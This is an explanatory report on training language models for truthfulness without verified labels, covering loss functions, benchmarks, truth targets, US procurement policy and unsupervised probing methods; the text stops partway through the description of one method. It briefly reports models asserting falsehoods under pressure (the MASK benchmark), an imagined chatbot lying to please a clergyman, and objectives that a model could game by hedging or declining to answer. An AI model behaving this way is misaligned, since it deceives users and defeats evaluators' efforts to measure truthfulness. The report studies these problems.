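# Training language models for truthfulness without verified labels, and testing source-weighted objectives against accuracy

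## Why does ordinary training not teach a model to tell truth from falsehood?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until its probabilities fit a very large body of text, most of it from the public web. Almost none of that text is labelled as true or false. The training program receives a health ministry's page on vaccines and a page of rumours about them in the same form, as strings of tokens.

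People still use these models to answer factual questions, so their truthfulness, the degree to which what they assert is true, matters. Truthfulness is measured claim by claim, where a claim is a single statement that is either true or false. A verified label is a judgement of whether a claim is true or false, made by checking it against evidence. If every claim in the training text had a verified label, training for truthfulness would be a fairly ordinary engineering problem. But hardly any claims have one, and the standard training objective does not refer to truth.

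### The next-token loss

That objective is the next-token loss. For each token in the training text, the program takes the probability q that the model gave to that token in light of the text before it. It then adds up the logarithms and puts a minus sign in front:

L = −Σ log q(token | context)

A high probability on the token that actually follows adds little to the loss L, and a low probability adds a lot. Training changes the parameters to reduce L.

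Suppose that continuation i follows a given context with frequency pᵢ, and that the model assigns it probability qᵢ. The average loss in that context is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. The entropy doesn't depend on q. The divergence measures the mismatch between p and q, and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies of its training text.

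Calling an ambulance in Japan is free, but at least one language model has answered that it normally costs money. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) recorded this error in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* while building a Japanese benchmark. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 70% of the relevant texts complete the sentence "Calling an ambulance in Japan..." with "costs money" and 30% with "is free". A model that gives the falsehood a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms, while a model that gives the truth 90% has a loss of 1.64. Training would push the second model back towards the falsehood because it predicts this text less well. More text of the same kind or a bigger model would not help, since both only bring the probability the model gives the falsehood closer to 70%.

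The loss also depends on wording, which has little to do with truth. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that, when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, answers "idk, probably Paris?" nearly every time. The model is nearly always right, but its loss is very high because hardly any text contains those words. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, will probably have a lower loss.

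### What a model can learn about truth anyway

The 70% in the ambulance example is an average over all contexts, but the loss applies to each context separately. If forum posts make up 80% of the texts and are wrong 85% of the time, and official pages make up 20% and are wrong 10% of the time, the overall rate is still 70%. A model that can tell the two apart by style can give the falsehood a probability of 85% in forum posts and 10% in official pages. This lowers its average loss from 0.61 to 0.40, so next-token training does favour working out who is writing.

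*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) assumes that many agents with different beliefs and styles produced the training text, and that truthful agents share enough features to form a group, or persona. It hypothesizes that a model infers the persona from the context and continues in it. The hypothesis leaves open whether the shared features relate to truth or only to the surface of truthful writing. This matters because a model that had learned only the surface would treat a confident falsehood in an official style as true.

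Telling true statements from false ones can also help a model predict text without any cue from style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Over longer training, it learned to separate true from false along a direction in its internal activations, which lowered its loss because one false statement made another more likely to follow. The pattern also appeared in their experiments on real pretrained models. The mechanism is presumably weakest for falsehoods in otherwise accurate writing, where common misconceptions often appear.

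Developers can use a model's internal representation of truth to choose its training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out which of the model's own statements it represents as true. Wikipedia supported 30% of the claims in biographies written by one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Further training on Wikipedia text raised this to 55%, while training instead on the model's own statements, filtered by the probe, raised it to 77%. Part of the gain over the original model probably comes from brevity, since answers shrank from about 63 claims to about 10. But the two retrained versions were about equally brief, so brevity probably doesn't explain the difference between them. The probes still relied on an outside source, because they learned from labels that an automatic checker had made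 by comparing claims with Wikipedia.

So "ordinary training does not teach a model to tell truth from falsehood" is too strong if it means that nothing inside the model marks the difference. The problem is in the model's output, because in the middle of a forum post the loss-minimising model still assigns the ambulance falsehood a probability of 85%, however well its activations separate true from false.

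### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Truthfulness is how well a model's assertions match the facts. Honesty is how well they match what the model internally represents as true. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches the share of claims made at that confidence that are true.

Suppose a model has absorbed the forum version and internally represents the ambulance as costing money. When a user asks whether it is free, the model answers, "It's free, I'm 90% sure." This answer is truthful by luck, but dishonest because it contradicts the model's internal representation. Calibration is measured over many answers, so the model is badly calibrated if only 60% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are true. Now suppose the same model answers, "It costs money, I'm 60% sure," and 60% of its answers at that confidence are true. That answer is false, even though it is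 honest and well calibrated.

Larger models tend to be more accurate, but not more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models neutral factual questions and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then compared that belief with what the model said when the prompt gave it a reason to say something false. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87), meaning how well beliefs matched the facts, and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and belief was inferred from the models' answers, so a model that gave the same false answer to every neutral question would pass as honest. Still, a test of factual knowledge evidently cannot replace a test of honesty.

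A model that gives the ambulance falsehood a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated to its training text, but it would be a mistake to read that number as confidence about ambulance fees. On many subjects, a probability that matches the text is also a reasonable measure of confidence about the facts, because writers mostly get well-known facts right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after next-token training and less so after reinforcement learning.

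### Errors that clean text would leave

One might hope to fix all this by deleting every falsehood from the text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained model would still produce some. Their argument turns generation into a sorting task. Mix valid statements half and half with random plausible errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

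error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. δ should be small after ordinary training, because otherwise rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. No pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so the misclassification rate stays high, which keeps the error rate high too. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

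A program can avoid errors despite the theorem. For example, it could look up answers in a table of correct ones and return "I don't know" for everything else, but its output would match the frequencies of ordinary text very poorly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gives an earlier version of the argument, finds no comparable statistical reason for errors about arithmetic or about facts that recur in the training text.

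Copied and invented falsehoods therefore need different remedies. The model copied the ambulance error from its training text, so better text would reduce it. An invented birthday comes from a lack of evidence, and selecting better sources won't help if none of them gives the real date.

### The stages of training, and where a truth signal can enter

Pretraining comes first and applies the next-token loss to most of the training text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team gathered 9.31 trillion tokens in about ten billion documents and trained on a mix of 5.93 trillion. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04% of that mix. A classifier scored each web page for quality, and the best pages could enter the mix up to seven times. The team had trained the classifier with chat logs, instruction data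 and plain-language explanations as examples of high quality, and ordinary web text as examples of low quality. No step checked whether a page's claims were true, so a clear, well-organised false page could score well.

Fine-tuning continues training with much the same loss on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. A common variant takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts about 45 billion tokens in all of Olmo 3's training after the base model, under 1% of the pretraining figure. At this scale people can choose examples with some care, but the model still learns to imitate whoever wrote the answers, including their mistakes.

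Reinforcement learning works differently. The model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored well. In the standard form that Tian and colleagues set out, the training program maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The second term, with strength β, keeps the model from drifting too far. The frequency of a claim in web text has no place in r, so a developer could reward truth directly, given some way to compute it. For much of mathematics and code a program can do that. For ambulance fees somebody has to supply the answer.

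Rewards can also encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this right-or-wrong grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for an error, which is nine points at t = 0.9. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t.

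Developers can thus add a truth signal in three ways. They can choose or weight the training texts. In the ambulance example, counting every official page ten times would lower the falsehood from 70% to 31%. They can also show the model information along with a text, such as its web address, so that it can more easily learn separate frequencies for each source. Or they can reward the model for its answers.

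### Why verified labels are scarce

All three would be straightforward with enough verified labels, but the first obstacle is the number needed. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators, who together spent nine minutes on each. If web text contains one checkable claim per hundred tokens, which is a rough guess, Olmo 3's training mix would hold some 59 billion claims, and checking them all at that price would cost about $445 billion. Many claims repeat, so the actual cost would be lower, perhaps much lower. But Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, which would pay for roughly 370,000 checked claims.

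Checking can be faster. In earlier work that Tian and colleagues cite, professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check a whole short biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. The annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, checked about 350 claims an hour. They only marked claims correct or incorrect, whereas the annotators on the Japanese benchmark had up to ten web pages to read per claim and recorded the passage that decided it. Even at 350 an hour, checking 59 billion claims would take about 85,000 working years.

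Using a language model to check claims is cheap, but the resulting labels include the model's errors. GPT models labelled all of *MUCH* for about $50. Niwa and colleagues tested six models on a scale where random guessing scores 0.31. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 from memory alone, and between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the passage that settled the claim. One small model accepted 54% of claims when shown the claim and the evidence, and 93% when also shown the answer the claim came from.

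Labels also go out of date. Of the 85 questions behind the Japanese benchmark, 46% have answers that can change, some within days and others over years. The answer may change because a company changes its product range or because the law changes. A label on such a claim is correct only as of a particular date, and web text is often undated.

Some claims also cannot be settled, whatever the budget for annotators. On the same benchmark, 29% of claims stayed unsettled, although the annotators nearly always had pages to consult and one annotator's finding either way was normally enough to settle a claim. The questions came from misleading posts on Japanese social media, so the share in ordinary text may well be lower. One unsettled claim gave the minute of a baseball player's birth, and another reported a non-public agreement. Evidence on those two claims may exist somewhere, but the evidence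 needed to check a forecast of next year's inflation does not exist yet.

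## What should a training objective count as true?

Like forecasts, sentences from novels and statements such as "the government should raise the minimum wage" are hard to label. A developer who wants to reward true claims has to decide in advance how to label such cases, which means choosing a target, the property that the label "true" should record.

A training objective could count a claim as true by at least five standards: the claim matches the facts, a reference work supports it, experts agree on it, people who usually disagree with each other accept it, or it helps predict later evidence. Most everyday claims get the same result under all five, so the choice of standard matters only in harder cases.

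### Five candidate targets

People ordinarily use "truth" to mean correspondence to the facts. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, adopts a minimal version of this definition, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The strongest argument for this target is that it allows everybody to be wrong, because neither a vote nor a decree changes the facts. But the definition doesn't provide a labeller. Outside mathematics and code, a person or a machine has to judge the evidence, and the label records that judgement. The remaining four targets are best seen as ways of approximating this one.

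Support in a reference work such as Wikipedia is the easiest approximation of truth to apply, because editors have already weighed the evidence and an annotator or a language model only has to compare the claim with the article. Anyone can repeat the comparison, and editors can correct mistakes. It typically fails where coverage is missing. Most people, streets and small companies have no article, so a checker that treats "unsupported" as "false" will train a model to avoid true but obscure statements. Errors in the reference work also end up in the labels.

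For technical claims, a survey or panel of specialists can be a better standard of truth than an encyclopedia. Specialists have read the studies and know which ones are badly designed, and encyclopedia editors mostly rely on specialists anyway. However, somebody has to decide who counts as a specialist, and specialists can all make the same mistake.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, illustrates the danger with an imaginary chatbot called LatGPT. The year is 1543, Copernicus has just argued that the Earth goes round the Sun, and a clergyman asks LatGPT, which learned from church texts, whether he is right. The post gives three possible replies:

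- LatGPT reasons that Copernicus is probably right but that the clergyman would be angry, and says that heliocentrism is false. This is dishonest.
- LatGPT reasons that heliocentrism contradicts the Pope, believes it to be false and says so. This is honest but not truth-seeking.
- LatGPT reasons that astronomical data are a better guide than the Pope, and says that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations. This is honest and truth-seeking.

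The post defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge, through reasoning, the beliefs it absorbed in training. An objective that rewarded agreement with the recognised authorities of 1543 would have fully rewarded the sincere denial. This is a strong argument against using consensus as the target, but a much weaker one against using it as evidence, since most people who challenge an expert consensus are presumably wrong. The post concedes that a model can't challenge its beliefs indiscriminately. Adding "when the change is towards the truth" to the definition would only bring back the question of what truth is. The post considers predictive power, alignment with fundamental reality, and surviving attempts at falsification, and finds all of them hard to use in training outside fields like mathematics.

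A training objective could use ordinary raters and count a claim as true when people who usually disagree agree on it. Bridging algorithms, which some social media platforms use, give more weight to agreement between opposed camps than to agreement within one. Neither camp can then decide the label alone, which helps with politically charged claims. But opponents can share a mistake. In 1543, a Catholic and a Lutheran would probably have agreed that the Sun goes round the Earth. And if one camp rejects a well-supported claim, the objective won't count it as true. Evans and colleagues give the example of evolution and intelligent design, where the evidence is unambiguous but powerful interests want to influence the answer.

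If the target is success in predicting later evidence, the labels come from events that somebody only has to record. Later evidence doesn't depend on what anyone believed when the claim was made, so it can show that every authority was wrong. It can also take a very long time to arrive. Copernicus's model predicted the positions of the planets about as well as the old Earth-centred one did. The big improvement came with Kepler's elliptical orbits, which he published from 1609 onwards. For more than sixty years after Copernicus published his model, this target would have given the false theory about the same score as the better one.

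Many claims also imply nothing that anyone is likely to observe. The LatGPT post describes an attempt to get round this by measuring how much a model's answer helped a separate "predictor" model to predict related information, such as web search results. Scores from different predictors agreed only partly, and they had zero correlation with rankings on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The missing correlation proves little, because user votes are a poor measure of truth. The disagreement between predictors is more serious, because the label would depend on which predictor the developer chose.

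### Six claims under five targets

The table shows what label each target would give to six claims if a model asserted them in October 2026.

| Claim | Facts | Reference work | Expert consensus | Agreement across camps | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born on 7 November 1867. | True | True | True | True | Usually none; a newly found record could count |
| Joe Biden is president of the United States. | False now; true from January 2021 to January 2025 | False in a current edition, true in one from 2023 | False | False | False |
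| Eating an egg a day raises the risk of heart disease. | True or false, but nobody is sure which | "Evidence is mixed", so no label | No label while experts disagree | Possibly a label, but one based on lay opinion | A label only if good new studies appear |
| US consumer prices will rise by more than 3% in 2027. | Not knowable yet | None | A probability | At best a shared guess | True or false from early 2028 |
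| The government should raise the minimum wage. | No label | None; it can report who holds the view | A majority opinion | "True" if both camps favour it | None |
| "The clocks were striking thirteen." (from the opening of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*) | None as fiction | Confirms the quotation only | None | None | None |

A sentence that has gone out of date, such as one about who holds an office, needs one label as training text and another as an answer. A 2023 news article that called Biden the president was accurate, and an objective that marked it as false would penalise a good source for being old. But a model that answers a user's question today should be judged by today's facts.

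The egg claim has a truth value, or perhaps several, since the effect of eating an egg may depend on who eats it and what it replaces. But no labeller can assign one with any confidence. It is probably best to leave the claim unlabelled and label related claims instead, such as what a particular review found or how many people took part in a trial. A forecast is easier to label because its outcome will eventually be known. Until then, a developer can record the model's stated probability. Evans and colleagues note that evaluators can sometimes judge a forecast sooner, for example by comparing a claim about a place's weather on a particular day next year with the usual weather there.

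Philosophers disagree about whether normative statements can be true. A training objective doesn't have to resolve this, because none of the five targets can separate the truth of "the government should raise the minimum wage" from the labeller's values. The two targets based on human agreement would still often produce a label. In most countries, "governments should ban child labour" would easily count as true under them, but the label would only measure how widely people share a value. Normative statements should get no truth label, even when an experiment mixes them with mathematics. The claim that a higher minimum wage reduces employment does have a truth value, however contested, because it is about cause and effect.

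The line from Orwell's novel should have no truth value either, because Orwell wasn't asserting anything about real clocks when he wrote it. "Orwell's novel opens with clocks striking thirteen" is a true claim, and "the clocks in London struck thirteen this morning" is a claim that is almost certainly false. So a labelling process has to determine whether a sentence is a claim, and about what, before it can determine whether the claim is true.

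### How TruthfulQA drew the line

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is an early and influential benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" It counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. "Libras have friendly personalities" is therefore false, even though it is true within astrology. GPT-3's answer that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics was also false.

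Lin and colleagues count an answer as true if it corresponds to the facts, but their labels came mostly from reference works. They took true answers from Wikipedia or another listed source and graded the models' answers themselves. Around 80% of the models' answers closely matched one of the reference answers. About 19% were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense, for which no source was appropriate.

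The graders gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed score. "Mostly true" scored 0.9, "sometimes true" 0.2 and "false" 0. Subjective answers and answers with no truth value scored 0.5. The main results counted any answer that scored at least 0.5 as truthful, so answering "No" to "Why do veins appear blue?" passed. An answer that contradicted itself scored 0.49 and failed. "I have no comment" received the full score of 1, so a model could get a perfect score by giving that answer to every question.

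Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately from truth, giving "no comment" only 0.1 when the question had an answer. That works for a benchmark, where readers can look at both scores. But a developer who used the truth score alone as a reward would train the model to decline to answer, or to write sentences that say too little to be false. Leaving claims without a truth value out of the reward would be safer than scoring them at one half.

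People disagreed about some labels even though every question had a source. Lin and colleagues asked one outsider to choose between true and false reference answers and another to answer questions with internet access. They estimated from the results that people who read their instructions would dispute 2–6% of the evaluations. They then revised 43 questions to make them less ambiguous. Disagreement at that rate hardly mattered in 2021, when the best model in their main tests was truthful on 58% of questions and the human participant on 94%, but it would matter a good deal when comparing two models that differ by a point or two.

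### Negligent falsehoods

Because neither a model nor its judges will always know what is false, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard does not depend on why the system made the statement or what it believed. They prefer it to a standard of honesty because an AI system's beliefs are hard to identify, and because rewarding a system for both honesty and a convenient falsehood could train it to believe the falsehood.

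Under one version of the proposal, evaluators with all the known evidence score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. Benchmark AI systems, trained to approximate the evaluators' scores with limited resources, also score it. If both scores fall below a threshold, the statement is negligent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.3 and a sales bot says a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one kind. The evaluators give the claim 0.1 and the benchmark systems give it 0.2, so it is negligent. If the benchmark systems had given it 0.8, perhaps because people discovered the flaw only later, the claim would still be false but not negligent.

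An ambiguous statement's score is the average of its accuracy under each interpretation, weighted by the share of listeners who would interpret it that way. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true of height and false of volume. If 80% of listeners would think of height, the score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Evans and colleagues also worry that averaging accuracy over many claims would penalize serious falsehoods too lightly. Ten statements that are each 0.1 short of full accuracy would lower the average as much as one outright falsehood. They suggest measuring each lapse as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where a higher a puts more weight on serious falsehoods. With a = 2, the ten small lapses add up to 0.1, while the outright falsehood still counts as 1.

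On contested questions, the standard depends on how confidently a system makes a claim. A system that flatly says "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" could be negligent. It could say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, as long as it adds that many people read the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. The standard therefore allows LatGPT's truth-seeking answer, which was suitably unsure. But it would also allow LatGPT's sincere denial, because evaluators in 1543 would have rated that denial accurate, as would benchmark systems trained on the same church texts.

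The obvious way to game this standard is to hedge everything. Evans and colleagues expect constant caveats to irritate users and developers to respond by cutting them. Elsewhere in the paper, they doubt that market forces will supply enough truthfulness, partly because consumers can't detect every falsehood. The two positions are compatible, since anyone can see a caveat. But irritation won't stop a model from hedging on questions where its users prefer doubt. Another problem for training is that the standard identifies statements to penalise but gives much less guidance on what to reward.

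The paper considers having statements judged by small groups of experts, by decentralised systems like Wikipedia or prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes), or by AI systems working with or without people. It suggests several tiers of evaluation. Cheap software would handle most statements by predicting what a full investigation would conclude, and a few cases would go to expert panels or to juries with time to study the issue. This would suit training fairly well, because the software could supply the reward and the investigations could check the software.

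Evans and colleagues take seriously the risk of political capture, in which a government might appoint sympathetic judges whose rulings could persist through precedent or through AI systems trained on them. They propose basing judgements on evidence more than precedent, keeping many of them provisional, and perhaps having several evaluating bodies. They also consider any ban on expressing an opinion, even with caveats, a warning sign.

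### Truth-seeking as a condition of US government contracts

Some of these questions are now public policy. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual prompts truthfully, "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars them from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

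The truth-seeking principle is close to correspondence, with an allowance for uncertainty much like the one in *Truthful AI*. Neither the principle nor the guidance that followed in December 2025 from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, settles who decides which information is reliable. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells federal agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to request from vendors an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, and a summary document about the model, system or data. Agencies may also ask for more, such as accuracy scores or the results of bias tests. The memo names no benchmark, pass mark or adjudicator. In effect, the evidence of truthfulness comes from vendors' own documents and users' complaints.

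The rules were still changing in 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirement on to its own buyers in May. The General Services Administration, which does much of the government's purchasing, had drafted a standard contract clause in March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that their systems complied. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped the qualifier, so contractors would have to ensure compliance. The June draft would also require the government to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A legal commentary on LexBlog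 had already criticized the March draft for ambiguity in how the principles would be evaluated. The stricter duty makes that ambiguity riskier for contractors.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) defends the order as protecting Americans from outputs that ideology has made less accurate. The order's example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for images. If a user wanted a historical picture, those changes were errors under any of the five targets. The order is also narrower than some of the rhetoric around it. It covers government purchases, says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and calls for guidance that gives vendors leeway in how they comply.

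Critics think the order will affect chatbots more widely. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) reported that the order encourages technology companies to censor their chatbots, and compared it to China's state-driven approach. The order also takes a side on a contested question while calling for models to be neutral. Its opening section counts the incorporation of concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of an ideology that displaces truth, but people disagree about how far those concepts describe the world, and part of that disagreement is empirical. In the order's defence, that passage explains its purpose, while the operative principle calls for models to acknowledge uncertainty. Vought's restatement of the neutrality principle also leaves out the words "such as DEI".

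Evans and colleagues feared capture through the appointment of sympathetic judges, but here there is no dedicated judge to appoint. The more likely risk is that vendors guess what the current administration would object to and train their models accordingly. Those guesses could go out of date quickly. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and a later president could revoke the order. AIP's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government Act of 2025* tracks a House bill that would write the order into law. The bill had five Republican co-sponsors and no Democratic ones.

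## Can a model's own consistency supply the signal?

Whichever target a developer chooses, the labels have to come from somewhere, and the cheapest possible source is the model itself. If one of its answers is that ambulances in Japan are free and another is that patients are billed for them, at least one is wrong. A program can detect the contradiction without any information about Japan. Unsupervised elicitation means drawing accurate answers from a pretrained model without verified labels, and most of its methods rely on some form of consistency.

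A set of claims must be consistent to be true, but it can be consistent and still false. Take ten unrelated claims and their negations. Logic requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings, of which one is right. Links between the claims would rule out some of the wrong labellings, but not an error whose parts fit together. In 1543, for example, the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth fitted both scripture and the physics of the day. A method based on consistency therefore needs another way to choose among the consistent labellings, and its accuracy largely depends on how it chooses.

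### Contrast-Consistent Search

The simplest method uses only negation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses a model's internal activations instead of its answers. CCS writes out a yes-no question with each possible answer: "Is an ambulance free in Japan? Yes" and "Is an ambulance free in Japan? No". It then runs the model on each text and records the activations at the last token.

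The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, the program subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A probe then converts what remains into a probability that the text is true. Call this p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe, without changing the model, to lower the average of

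[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would satisfy that condition, so the other term penalizes the probe unless one probability is close to zero. The 0.5 probe has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

A probe that gives 0.1 and 0.9 also has a loss of 0.01, although its answer is the opposite. CCS sorts the texts into two groups, and the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues describe a way to decide this without labels, but in their evaluation they report the better of the two possible accuracies.

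The tests covered six models and ten datasets. Across the five models that had not trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after a correction that made both possible answers equally common, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Most of the datasets asked about things like the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article, so these results are weaker evidence about factual knowledge than the word "truth" suggests.

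The results were more striking when prompts began with a series of wrongly answered questions. Most models were largely unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is some evidence that a probe can recover a correct answer when the model's output is wrong, as it is when a model completes a forum post about ambulances.

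### Features that pass the same test

Negation consistency is a very weak condition. Let h be any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, with h equal to 1 or 0. If a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the bracketed term is h − (1 − (1 − h)) = 0, and the smaller of h and 1 − h is also 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its output may depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

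Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They also prove, for a slightly corrected loss, that for any CCS probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with exactly the same loss. The theorems don't establish that training will find these probes, or that a linear probe could express them. Training might still favour truth for some other reason.

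To see what training finds in practice, the researchers ran film reviews through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and randomly ended half the prompts with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". Before this change, CCS and two standard clustering methods separated positive from negative reviews well. Afterwards, their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word every time.

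Another version tested the effect of opinions, which are more common in real data than the stray word "banana". The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and then gave her view of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text in question. Instead, earlier examples showed her misclassifying every text about a company because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer on such texts, while staying fairly accurate on other topics. The two clustering methods mostly gave the right answer.

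CCS also agreed with one of those methods, principal component analysis (PCA), more often than their accuracies alone would predict. PCA finds the direction along which activations vary most and doesn't use negation consistency. So the consistency loss probably contributes little, and CCS mostly finds whatever feature is most prominent after the effect of "Yes" and "No" is removed, whether or not that feature is truth.

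Farquhar and colleagues doubt that so few features of a model behave like truth that a researcher could list them and pick out the right one. To predict web text, a model needs to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the facts are. For the same reason, they expect that adding more rules of logic to the loss wouldn't solve the problem. This seems right for beliefs that people have worked out carefully, though stricter rules should at least exclude arbitrary features, such as whether the word "banana" appears in the prompt.

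### Internal Coherence Maximization

A stronger kind of coherence relates claims to each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

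P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a label, given the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true". The constant α, which starts at 50, weights predictability relative to contradictions. ICM resembles peer prediction, which scores one person's report by how well it predicts other people's, except that ICM uses a single model instead of many people.

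Two pairs of opposing claims show how this works: honesty is more harmless than lying, or the reverse, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, or the reverse. Only one claim in each pair can be true, so logic allows four labellings. Approving of honesty and correct code scores well because each label helps the model predict the other. Approving of honesty and cheating scores badly. Approving of lying and cheating is as consistent as approving of honesty and correct code, but it scores lower because the model assigns those labels a lower probability, given what it has learned about the word "harmless". ICM uses the words themselves, so it has less trouble than CCS in telling "true" from "false".

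Trying every labelling of a few thousand examples is impossible, so the program searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, preferably one logically linked to those it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
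4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, it accepts with probability exp(Δ/T).

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, so the program accepts fewer changes for the worse. With the published settings, it would accept a drop of 5 points about 61% of the time at the first step and about 1% of the time after 5,000 steps. Accepting some of these changes early helps the program escape a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

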